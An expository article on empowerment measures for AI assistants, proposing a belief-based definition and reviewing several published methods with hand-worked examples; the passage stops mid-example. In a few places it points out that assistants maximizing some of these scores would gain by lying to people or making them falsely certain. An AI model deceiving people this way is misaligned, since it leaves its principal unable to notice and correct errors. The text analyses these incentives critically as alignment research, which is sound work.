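# Defining empowerment over a person's beliefs instead of world states

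## Channel capacity, hidden states and beliefs

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it as a drive that could guide any animal or robot without a particular goal, and summarized it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Researchers have since designed AI assistants that try to raise a human's empowerment instead of their own.

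A person can have many options without knowing what they are. An airline passenger in the pilot's seat could use the levers to send the aircraft to thousands of different places over the next hour, but doesn't know what any of the levers do. One common way of computing empowerment gives this passenger the same score as the pilot, because the calculation depends only on what the levers do to the aircraft.

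For AI systems, the gap matters most when something has gone wrong. Consider an AI assistant that picks its actions to raise some measure of its principal's empowerment, where the principal is the person it serves and who is meant to be able to correct it. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its principal understand, correct, redirect or stop it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give one reason to track the power people retain: as AI agents spread through workplaces and institutions, human control can erode through many transfers that each look unremarkable. A person cannot correct a problem they don't know about. Suppose an assistant has been sending its principal's invoices to the wrong address for a month, with a working off switch on the screen the whole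 time. The switch is no use to a principal who hasn't noticed the error, and not much more use to one who has noticed but thinks the switch logs them out of their email.

### Mutual information and capacity

The mathematics comes from communication engineering, and most of it from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A channel takes an input X and returns an output Y, with a fixed probability p(y|x) of each output for each input. The entropy of Y,

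H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at it. A fair coin has 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a foregone conclusion has 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The second form is the relevant one for a receiver, because it measures how much seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the input.

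Shannon's example shows why counting errors is not enough to measure how much information a line carries. A source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one in a hundred. The line carries 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. On receiving a 0, they should give 99% probability to a 0 having been sent and 1% to a 1, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty per digit. If the line were so noisy that each output was a coin toss unrelated to the input, it would carry no information, but half the digits would still be right by chance, and subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second.

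Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel. Somebody who sends nothing but zeros down a perfect line transmits no information. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

Capacity is then a property of the channel alone. Klyubin and colleagues add that mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show which variable causes the other, whereas capacity assumes complete control over the input. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) make the same point in terms of interventions. One has to set X directly and observe Y, because otherwise a common cause could be mistaken for X's influence on Y.

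Without noise, each input always leads to the same output, so H(Y|X) is zero and mutual information equals H(Y). With m reachable outputs, entropy is largest when all m are equally likely, which the sender can arrange by picking one input for each output and using them equally often. The capacity is therefore log₂ m. It depends on the number of outputs someone can tell apart, and extra inputs that lead to the same outputs don't increase it. Shannon illustrates the noisy case with three symbols, where the first is always received correctly and the other two can be mistaken for each other. If they never are, the capacity is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If they are swapped half the time, the receiver can't distinguish them, so the pair works as one symbol and the capacity drops to 1 bit.

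The second case is a two-way channel that flips its input with probability p. The uncertainty left in the output, once the input is known, is the same whichever input the sender chose:

H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

The output can have at most 1 bit of entropy, which it reaches when the sender uses both inputs equally. So the capacity is 1 − H₂(p). It is 0.919 bits at a flip rate of 1%, 0.39 at 15%, and 0 at 50%.

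The curve then rises again, reaching 1 bit at p = 1, where the channel flips every digit. A receiver who knows this can swap the 0s and 1s back and lose nothing, but a receiver who doesn't know it gets every digit wrong. The channel's capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because the formula depends only on p and not on what the receiver knows about p.

It is also unclear what a fraction of a bit means to someone who acts once. By Shannon's theorem, a sender who uses a channel many times can, with suitable coding, transmit at any rate up to the capacity with as few errors as they like, but not at a higher rate. A person who presses a 15%-faulty button once gets no benefit from coding and has a 15% chance of the wrong result. This problem disappears in a noiseless world, where the capacity is log₂ m and m is the number of outcomes the person can bring about without error.

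### What the 2005 definition put at the output

Klyubin and colleagues apply all this to an agent with actuators and sensors. The input is a sequence of n actions, which the agent fixes in advance and carries out without looking. The output is the reading of the agent's own sensor after the last of them:

empowerment = max over p(actions) of I(actions; sensor reading n steps later).

Empowerment has been described as the "perceived amount of influence or control" an agent has over the world. An agent with a hundred different actions has zero empowerment if their results always look the same to it.

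Their first experiment shows how much empowerment depends on what the agent senses. An agent on an infinite grid can step left, right, forward or back, or stay put. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so if it senses its own position, its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. If the grid also contains a box the agent can push, and the sensor reports the box's position too, empowerment rises near the box because two paths that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. It reaches as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 221 distinguishable outcomes. If the sensor doesn't report the box's position, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still move the box.

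In *Empowerment*, published the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defended this choice of output. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know that you have this control, and under their definition it does not count as yours. How much influence an agent appears to have from a "god's eye view" is irrelevant. They also allowed the output to be any function of what comes after the actions, including the agent's memory if it has one, rather than only a single sensor reading. Using a person's later beliefs as the output would therefore be an unusual but legitimate application of the 2005 formalism.

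Much later work uses the state of the world, rather than the agent's sensor reading, as the channel's output. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues restate the 2005 definition this way, as does *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026). *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) presents the full-state version as the original and the sensed version as its generalization, which reverses the historical order. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the correct order. As Catenacci Volpi and Polani explain in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, the substitution is harmless when the agent observes the whole state, because sensor and state are then interchangeable and the two capacities are equal.

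State empowerment is the capacity from the person's actions to later world states, computed at the true current state. Observation empowerment is the capacity from the person's actions to what they later observe. For the agent that cannot see its pushable box, state empowerment reaches 7.79 bits, while observation empowerment stays at 5.93. The difference of 1.86 bits is control that the agent has but will never notice.

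Even the sensor version covers only part of what a person might need to know, because seeing the result of an action is different from knowing beforehand which action produces which result. The formula uses the probabilities of the actual world, not the agent's beliefs about them, so Salge and colleagues separate an agent's actual empowerment from the estimate it would form using its own, possibly poor, model. If the passenger in the cockpit had a perfect view of every instrument, they could see what each lever did after pulling it, but they would be no better able to choose which lever to pull first.

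### Hidden states and beliefs

Representing what a person does not know requires a model in which something is hidden from them. The usual choice is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought from operations research to artificial intelligence. In a POMDP, the world has a true state that the agent never sees directly. Each action changes the state with known probabilities, and the agent then receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the new state.

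*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) describes an agent that walks on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. The agent always knows its position and energy, but whether a source holds food is hidden. When it stands on a source, it observes whether food is there. From anywhere else, its observation of that source is equally likely to be right or wrong. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given everything it has observed so far. Its behavior can depend only on its position, energy and belief, so food that it doesn't believe is there has no effect on where it walks.

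Bayes' rule turns an old belief b into a new one b′ after an action a and an observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′) × Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s), summing over the old states s.

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state. The factor in front weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add to 1.

The standard classroom example is the tiger problem, which appears in a *POMDP Tutorial* hosted by Bielefeld University. A tiger is behind either the left door or the right one, and listening gives the correct side with probability 0.85. Suppose the listener starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. The left door gets weight 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, and the right door gets 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Rescaling the weights to sum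 to 1 gives a belief of 0.85 for the left. A second sound from the left gives weights of 0.7225 and 0.0225, which raises the belief to 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right, the weights would have been equal and the belief would have returned to 0.5.

Here the flipping channel runs from the world to the person. If the listener mishears 15% of the time, the channel has p = 0.15, and listening once reduces their uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.61, a gain of 0.39 bits. A belief can also be sincere and correctly computed but still false. If the person listens twice, both sounds mislead them about one time in 44, leaving them 97% sure of the wrong door.

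Influence and knowledge have no necessary link. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, proves that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment while its whole history of actions and observations contains zero information about the hidden variable. An agent can also identify an n-bit hidden variable perfectly and have no empowerment. In one of Csaky's examples, a robot controls a light switch but never learns whether a latch is open. The proof shows that such worlds exist, but not how common they are. It still rules out using a high empowerment score as evidence that a person understands their situation.

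### Two buttons and two lamps

In a smaller world, readers can check every number by hand. This example is invented, and its figures come from applying the definitions above rather than from a published experiment.

A panel has two buttons, A and B, and two lamps, left and right, both off. A person presses one button once, and one lamp comes on. The wiring behind the panel is either straight or crossed, and the person can't see or change it.

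| | Straight wiring | Crossed wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | left lamp | right lamp |
| Press B | right lamp | left lamp |

The state of this world consists of which lamp is lit and how the buttons are wired to the lamps. State empowerment is the maximum mutual information, in bits, between the choice of button and the later state, given the true wiring. If the wiring is straight and the person presses A with probability q, the button determines the lamp, so H(lamp|button) = 0 and the mutual information is H₂(q), which reaches its maximum of 1 bit at q = ½. The wiring is also part of the later state, but pressing a button doesn't change it, so only two states are reachable and state empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

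With crossed wiring, the lamps swap places but the calculation is the same. This channel flips every digit, and its capacity is again 1 bit. An electrician who installed the panel scores 1 bit, as do a visitor who has never seen it before and a visitor who is certain that the wiring is straight when it is crossed.

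## Existing empowerment assistants and what the person knows

On the panel, the electrician and the misinformed visitor both score 1 bit because the calculation uses no information about either of them. The same check works on any assistant that tries to raise a person's empowerment. It keeps the world fixed and tests whether the score changes when the person is told something true, something false or nothing.

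An empowerment measure can treat the person's knowledge in three ways. Designers can leave it out of the formula, include it indirectly through a record or model of how the person actually behaves, or assume it is complete by describing a world in which everyone sees the whole state. These can overlap, since designers can use someone's recorded behavior and still assume that the person sees everything.

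### Counting what a person could reach

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for Assistance via Empowerment), built what was, to their knowledge, the first assistant of this kind that worked with real users. Assistants usually try to infer a person's goal, and they sometimes infer the wrong one. Du's team wanted to help without inferring anything. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and set the reward to

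task reward + c × (the person's empowerment in their current state).

The task reward covers general goals such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the empowerment term. This term is state empowerment, measured from a sequence of the person's actions to the state after the last action.

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C therefore gives the person as much empowerment as opening all four.

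In the first experiment, heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a grid. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which cell the person wants to reach. It samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of blocks and person. When the blocks surrounded the person at the center of the grid, this assistant got them to their goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. A second assistant, which inferred the goal from the person's movements, was faster, at 2.57 steps, when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was right. When it treated every cell as a candidate, it succeeded half the time. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave no further clues about the goal.

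Capacity is too slow to compute while someone plays a video game, so in their second experiment Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the final positions in 10 randomly simulated flights. Variance doesn't distinguish the pilot's influence from chance, so this substitute relies on the noise being low and even. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a copilot program that could override their control of the thrusters. Each person flew 50 episodes with a copilot trained with the empowerment bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed in 33% of episodes with the bonus and 17% without it. They also rated their control higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. If c was too high, the copilot tended to hover and prevent landing.

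Suppose somebody tells one of these players that the left thruster is broken when it works fine. The player stops using it, but the bonus stays the same because the simulated flights still use it. A true and useful message, such as "this copilot will brake for you, so steer early", might well raise the landing rate, but it wouldn't change the bonus either. The study couldn't have revealed this, because every participant got the rules and 25 practice episodes first. The gridworld assistant likewise assumes that the person can move into any free neighboring cell, whether or not they have noticed that it is free. The formula therefore leaves out the person's knowledge, and Du and colleagues don't discuss what the person knows or what happens if they see only part of the state.

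Information can still affect the assistant's total reward over an episode, because training adds up the bonus over every state the person passes through. On the grid, empowerment is highest at the center and lowest in the corners. An assistant that could talk would therefore gain by telling a person in a corner that what they want is at the center, and the gain would be the same whether or not this was true.

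Alex Turner, who has proved results about when optimal agents seek power, made a related point in an online comment on this work before he had read the paper properly. He liked the idea of increasing human control, but thought human power is best measured over the "policies which our cognitive algorithms can actually discover", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. He also worried that assuming optimal behavior could create strange incentives. Capacity doesn't measure power this way, because its best case can rely on action sequences that the passenger in the cockpit could never work out.

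### What a person's actual choices change

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped the maximum. Their measure, effective empowerment, uses the actions the person really takes:

effective empowerment = expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(person's action at t; later state | state at t).

The input is the person's current action, distributed as they actually behave, and the output is a state sampled from the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later terms and sets how far ahead that state tends to be, roughly ten steps at γ = 0.9. They dropped the maximum because a learning system has data on people as they are, and none on a more capable version of them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) also uses the term for the mutual information rather than its maximum.

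To estimate the quantity, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to match situations with the futures that really followed them. One score measures how well a later state fits the present state together with the person's action. A second score leaves out the person's action. Up to a constant, the difference between the two is

log [P(later state | state, person's action) / P(later state | state)],

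and its average is the mutual information. The difference is large when knowing what the person did helps to predict what came next, and the assistant receives it as its reward.

They compared the new method with Du's on the same kind of grid. With two blocks, the two assistants did about equally well. With more blocks, the new assistant did much better, while Du's did worse than one acting at random. They also tested the assistants in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated human partner trained to imitate recorded play. In a cramped kitchen, the new assistant's team scored 91, compared with 69 with a random assistant and 5 with Du's. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. No real people took part, which they list as a limitation.

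The score now depends on what the person does, so information can change it. The earlier panel, with straight wiring and a single press, illustrates the direction of the change. If q is again the probability of pressing A, effective empowerment is H₂(q). As before, the figures are hand calculations, not experimental results.

| The person wants | They hear | They press A | Capacity | Effective empowerment | They get the lamp they want |
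|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either lamp, equally often | The truth | Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | Always |
| Either lamp, equally often | That the wiring is crossed | Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | Never |
| Either lamp, equally often | Nothing, so they guess | Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | Half the time |
| Always the left lamp | The truth | Always | 1 bit | 0 bits | Always |
| Always the left lamp | That the wiring is crossed | Never | 1 bit | 0 bits | Never |
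| Always the left lamp | Nothing, so they guess | Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | Half the time |

If the person's wishes vary, no message changes the score. If they always want the left lamp, either telling them the truth or lying to them lowers the score by the entire bit, so the assistant does best by saying nothing. Somebody who knows what they want and how to get it is predictable, and a predictable action carries no information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this using directed information, a form of mutual information suited to agents who can react as they go. Once the goal is given, a person who pursues it without randomizing generates no directed information.

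Information can also raise the score. A visitor who hasn't noticed button B presses A every time and scores 0. If the assistant points out B and the visitor's wishes vary, the score can rise to 1 bit. But it rises just as much if the assistant mixes up which lamp each button controls, as long as the visitor starts using both buttons. Effective empowerment depends on how varied a person's behavior is, and beliefs affect it only by changing how varied that behavior is.

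Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the reward the person obtains, averaged over many possible goals. The proof assumes that the person is more likely to take an action the more reward it will actually bring. Such a person can make random mistakes but not systematic ones. The visitor who wants each lamp equally often and believes a lie about the wiring violates this assumption, and has 1 bit of effective empowerment but never succeeds.

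Designers of assistive interfaces have met the same problem. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recount, Reddy, Levine and Dragan pointed out in 2022 that randomly permuting an interface's keybindings doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state. They added a second term, the mutual information between the current state and the user's command, on the assumption that people issue noisier commands while they are adapting to an unintuitive interface. This is a sensible way to let confusion lower the score, but it works only if confusion makes commands noisier, and someone who is confidently wrong can issue commands as consistent as an expert's.

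Effective empowerment also falls under the third case, in which the designers assume complete knowledge. "We do not have separate observations for the human and robot," Myers and colleagues write, so both act on one shared state. On the panel, the person's policy may therefore depend on the wiring, even though the visitor can't see it. The method can still record that a visitor presses the same buttons whatever the wiring, but not why. An electrician who doesn't care which lamp comes on gets the same score as a visitor who can't tell which one will, if they press the buttons equally often. The method also can't represent telling the person about the wiring, because in the model they already see it.

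The paper lists the shared state as a limitation. It warns that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations might exploit the reward, but this warning concerns what the assistant sees, not what the person sees. The paper also describes a plan to test the method with "partial observability over the human's state", which could mean that the assistant can't see everything about the person's situation, or that the person can't.

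### Leaving the person the unpredictable parts

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to coding assistants, which suggest the next stretch of a program as somebody types. The state is the program text. The input is the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the person writes, and the output is the text that exists later:

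I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far).

They estimate only the right-hand side, from a single sample: the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to what the person wrote. Predictable text has a low score, so the assistant should write it and leave the person to make the next real decision. To train for this, they cut each program in a dataset at a random point, take the longest continuation for which

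−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η,

and teach the assistant to produce that continuation and stop. In the simulations η was 0.32, so the model had to give the whole continuation a probability of at least 80%. In the study with people η was 4, which lowers the requirement to about 6%.

The "person" in the training data was a language model, Gemma-3-27B, which had attempted 4,138 competitive programming problems. The dataset included both correct and incorrect attempts. The probabilities came from the untrained version of the assistant, which was given the code but not the problem. Gemma also stood in for the programmer on 554 test problems. It solved 17.6% of them with an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant trained this way, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative version of the same assistant.

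Eighteen people then worked on a Python problem, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the new assistant, and the other was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the new assistant more, and 61% found it more relevant, though with 18 people the relevance result could easily be chance. They accepted 8.08% of the new assistant's suggestions, against 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, against 12.9. The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333.

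Nothing computes an empowerment score while a programmer is using this assistant, so the question about true and false messages applies to the training rule. Suppose a programmer gets a true message that the input may contain duplicates, and adds an unusual check. The language model wasn't given the problem, so it assigns the check a low probability, and the rule counts the check as an influential choice. If the same message were false, the programmer might write the same check and get the same score. A programmer who got no message would write the standard loop and get a low score, even if the missing check made the program fail.

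The bound makes this worse. If nobody deletes the token, the later text still includes it and so leaves no uncertainty about it, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. A typo then counts as much as an equally surprising design decision.

The rule does have something going for it where knowledge is concerned. A person who writes the consequential parts of a program themselves at least knows that those parts are there. But what a language model finds obvious may be new to a beginner, who can accept ten lines of boilerplate without understanding any of them. Ellis and colleagues say nothing about partial observability or about what the programmer knows. The closest they come is a remark that a plausible suggestion can introduce a bug or confuse the person. To account for this in the simulations, they use a score that is 0 for an incorrect program and, for a correct one,

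0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

This counts reading suggestions as effort, at a fifth of the effort of writing code. It doesn't measure understanding, and neither did the study with people. The deletions are weak evidence about understanding, because people delete code when they change their minds as well as when they have misjudged it.

### Policies that people can discover

Myers's and Ellis's methods go part of the way toward Turner's standard. Effective empowerment uses a policy that the person has certainly discovered, because they are following it. It leaves out policies they would discover with a hint or five minutes of practice. The visitor who hasn't noticed button B scores 0 bits, although they would find it as soon as they looked down. For a single choice in a fixed state, the measures line up as follows:

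effective empowerment ≤ the most mutual information that any discoverable policy achieves ≤ capacity.

None of the three assistants computes the middle quantity, which is the one Turner asks for in his comment, at least if power means mutual information. Turner also expected accurate models of people to be hard to get. Ellis's language model is far from one, because it is a general model of code, used for every programmer regardless of what they believe about the problem. Myers's method comes closer because it learns from the behavior of the particular partner it assists, but so far every partner has been simulated.

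Computing the middle quantity, which counts only policies the person can discover, would help little as long as the score rewards variety. The passenger in the cockpit can't discover how to fly but can easily discover how to pull levers at random, which can produce a lot of mutual information. On the panel, choosing a button by coin toss achieves the full bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the input that achieves capacity as a randomization device, in contrast to a policy that pursues a goal. Limiting the measure to discoverable policies starts to matter when the score measures whether people can achieve their goals, because pulling levers at random will not land the plane. Turner's comment also suggested replacing empowerment with such a score, people's average ability to achieve goals.

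## Writing the definition for a partially observed world

A measure that responds to what people know must be defined for a world where the person and the assistant each see only part of the state, and where the person can be wrong about it. Myers's model instead assumes that everybody sees the whole state.

### A person, an assistant and a hidden state

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) supplies most of the model. The world has a state s, which may be hidden from both parties. At each step the person takes an action a and the assistant takes an action u. The next state is s′ with probability T(s′|s,a,u), and each party then receives an observation. The person observes o with probability O(o|s′,a,u), so the observation can depend on the new state and both actions. Each party chooses its next action from its own history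 of actions and observations. In the original game the person also has preferences that the assistant must learn, but empowerment doesn't use them.

The person's belief b now has to account for the assistant. Suppose the assistant's choice depends only on the current state, and write π̂(u|s) for the probability that the person thinks it would choose u. Bayes' rule becomes

b′(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) × π̂(u|s) × T(s′|s,a,u) × O(o|s′,a,u), summing over the old states s and the assistant's actions u.

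If the assistant has a memory, the person also needs a belief about its contents. The person may also be wrong about T and O, in which case the formula uses the person's versions of them.

Changing π̂ alone can reverse what a person concludes from the same message about the same wiring. Suppose a visitor to the panel thinks that straight and crossed wiring are equally likely, and the assistant tells them that the wiring is straight. A visitor who thinks the assistant always tells the truth becomes certain that the wiring is straight. One who thinks the assistant is right nine times out of ten believes this with probability 0.9. One who thinks the assistant says "straight" to everybody stays at 0.5, and one who thinks it always lies becomes certain that the wiring is crossed.

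Emmons and colleagues work out what a person would have to know for their beliefs to be calibrated, meaning that things they consider 80% likely happen 80% of the time. If the assistant follows a fixed policy, it is enough to know that policy and the rules of the game. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, the person also needs to know how it changes. A calibrated guess about which policy the assistant has can also be enough. For example, if 80% of assistants are truthful and the rest always say "straight", the visitor should believe the message "straight" with probability 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. Even this is a lot to expect of a person whose assistant is updated every few months.

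### The designer's choices

The input to the channel could be limited to physical actions, such as pressing a button, but questions are actions too. Suppose the person can ask the assistant any of twenty questions and would get a different answer to each. Asking changes neither the lamps nor the wiring, so the questions add nothing to state empowerment, but they give log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, of observation empowerment. That amount would be the same if the answers were twenty different proverbs, because it depends only on how many different answers the person can get, not on whether they are informative about the lamps or the wiring.

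The input can also be a whole policy, which specifies what the person will do after each possible observation. Information theorists have long used such inputs for channels with feedback. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* calls them code-functions and traces them to Shannon, who called them strategies. In a partially observed world, these policies can depend only on the person's own observations and actions. For example, someone who can't tell whether the wiring is straight can't follow the policy "press A if the wiring is straight."

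The designer can choose the later state, the later observation or the later belief as the output. A belief used as the output should be about the world outside the person. If it also covers what the person did, every action they can remember leads to a different belief, and the measure just counts actions.

The designer must also choose between the true dynamics, which make the score describe what would happen, and the dynamics the person believes in, which make it describe what they expect to happen. An assistant usually can't see the true state either, so in practice it would compute the score for each possible state and average the scores using its own belief. The person's uncertainty enters the measure differently, by averaging the channels first and then computing one score.

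The appendix of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* extends empowerment to hidden states by conditioning only on the agent's current observation. Two people looking at the same screen would get the same score, even if one had read the manual yesterday. Conditioning on the agent's belief avoids this problem because a belief depends on everything the agent has done and observed so far, as *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) sets out.

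### Reacting along the way

In the 2005 definition, the agent fixes its actions in advance. People rarely operate anything this way, and the difference is large when they are uncertain.

Suppose the visitor can press the panel's buttons twice, the first lamp goes out before the second press, and the output is the lamp that comes on last. The visitor thinks both wirings are equally likely. If they must decide on both presses beforehand, they can choose AA, AB, BA or BB. Each of these ends with the left lamp half the time, so the capacity, averaged over the visitor's belief, is 0 bits. If they can choose the second press after seeing the first lamp, they can press A, then press A again if the left lamp came on and B if it didn't. This always ends with the left lamp, and swapping the second press always ends with the right one, so the capacity is 1 bit.

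Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, brought feedback into empowerment using directed information, which James Massey had defined in 1990:

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁), summing over the steps t.

Each term measures how much the actions so far help to predict the newest observation, beyond what can be predicted from the earlier observations. Ordinary mutual information can overstate a person's influence when they react to what they observe. Suppose it rains on each of two days with probability ½, and on the second morning a person hangs up their umbrella to dry if it rained the day before. Their actions and the weather share 1 bit of mutual information, but all of it flows from the weather to the person. Hanging up an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the directed information from actions to weather is 0. *Plasticity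 as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates the general rule that the mutual information between two such sequences is always the sum of the information flowing in each direction. If the person fixes their actions in advance, no information flows back to them, and the mutual information equals the directed information from actions to observations.

Directed information uses the entire sequence of observations as its output, which can also change the answer. On the panel, AA always lights the same lamp twice and AB always lights one and then the other. A visitor who can't react can therefore choose whether the lamp changes, which gives them 1 bit of influence over the sequence of lamps, but they have no influence over which lamp comes on last.

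In their survey of 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios while costing much more to compute. Salge and Polani have since worked on a version that does include it, with Tiomkin, in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also let the person react, and they choose the whole trajectory as the output because this gives the largest, most generous figure. In their model, the person sees the entire state, and the assistant's behavior is part of the channel:

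p(s′|s,a) = Σ π(u|s) × P(s′|s,a,u), summing over the assistant's actions u.

Here π is the assistant's actual policy, and π̂ is what the person believes that policy to be. Calculating a belief measure requires π to predict what will happen and π̂ to predict how the person will interpret it.

### Formulas for the four measures

Let a now stand for everything the person does over n steps, either a fixed sequence of actions or a policy. Let Sₙ, Oₙ and Bₙ be the state, the person's observation and the person's belief after the last step. Every maximum is over the distribution p(a).

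State empowerment at the true state s = max I(a; Sₙ), with probabilities p(sₙ|s,a).

Observation empowerment at the true state s = max I(a; Oₙ), with probabilities p(oₙ|s,a).

Belief-averaged empowerment at belief b = max I(a; Y), with probabilities p(y|a) = Σ b(s) p(y|s,a), where Y is a later state or observation.

Belief empowerment at true state s and belief b = max I(a; Bₙ), with probabilities p(bₙ|s,b,a).

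The probabilities in the last formula come from the person's update rule. For a single step, one takes all the observations that would move the person from b to b′ and adds up their probabilities:

p(b′|s,b,a) = Σ p(o|s,a), summing over the observations o that turn b into b′.

*Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018) gives a standard formula that is almost the same, except that it computes the probability of o from the belief b. That is right for an agent planning from what it knows. For a person who may be mistaken, the observations should come from the true state and be interpreted as that person would interpret them.

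Belief-averaged empowerment is the variant closest to published work. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compute a version of it for a single foraging agent, averaging over the agent's belief about where food is. The output is the agent's later position, energy and food readings, and the agent cannot react to readings it gets along the way.

A designer who wants ignorance to lower the score has to leave the hidden facts out of the output Y. On the panel, a visitor with a 50/50 belief about the wiring has 0 bits of influence over the lamp from a single press, because pressing either button gives each lamp half the time. But if Y is the full state, it includes the wiring as well as the lamp. Anyone who knows both can work out which button the visitor pressed, so the capacity is 1 bit, the same as if there were no uncertainty.

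Capdepuy's thesis distinguishes two ways that information about the state can raise empowerment, and both apply to the panel. A visitor who learns the wiring after pressing a button can tell the buttons' effects apart, while one who learns it beforehand can choose a button to suit the wiring. Either raises the visitor's empowerment from 0 bits to 1, but only a visitor who learns the wiring before pressing can light the lamp they want.

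### Which measures limit which

If what the person observes depends only on the final state, then observation empowerment can't exceed state empowerment. One can split the information that the actions share with both outputs in two ways:

I(a; Sₙ,Oₙ) = I(a; Sₙ) + I(a; Oₙ|Sₙ) = I(a; Oₙ) + I(a; Sₙ|Oₙ).

Once the final state is known, the observation adds no information about the actions, so I(a; Oₙ|Sₙ) is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(a; Oₙ) ≤ I(a; Sₙ) for every way of choosing the actions, including the best one. The agent that couldn't see its pushable box was an example.

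The condition is easy to break because observations can depend directly on the latest actions, as in the model of Emmons and colleagues. If two buttons do nothing except make different clicks, the person has 1 bit of observation empowerment but no empowerment over the state. Treating the click as part of the state restores the inequality. The proof also requires the output to be the final observation rather than the whole sequence, because a lamp that flashes and goes out changes the sequence without changing the final state.

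A different inequality covers averaging. Salge and colleagues compare an agent that knows the state, an agent that has partial information about it (a "context"), and an agent that knows nothing. Averaged over the possible states, their empowerment can only fall in that order:

no information ≤ partial information ≤ full information.

Mixing several channels into one never gives more capacity than the separate channels have on average. On the panel, a visitor who knows nothing has 0 bits of empowerment and an electrician has 1. A visitor who glimpsed the wiring and would judge it correctly 85% of the time has 0.39 bits.

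This ordering holds only if the beliefs match how often each state occurs. For example, if the panel has no power but the visitor is sure it works as labeled, their belief-averaged empowerment is 1 bit and their state empowerment is 0. An assistant that maximized the belief-averaged measure would have a reason to make people certain, whether or not they were right.

Belief empowerment isn't limited by state empowerment. People remember what they did, so their later belief depends on their actions directly as well as through the state. The proof of the limit relies on belief carrying no further information about the actions once the final state is known, but a person's belief can reveal which button they pressed even then. With m possible action sequences, belief empowerment is still at most log₂ m, because information about the actions can't exceed their entropy.

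### A thermostat that isn't connected

Some thermostats have buttons that do nothing. Suppose one has two such buttons, labeled "high" and "low", and the heating stays on medium whichever is pressed. The thermostat has no display, and the measure covers only the next minute, which is too short for anyone to feel a difference. A guest believes that the buttons work.

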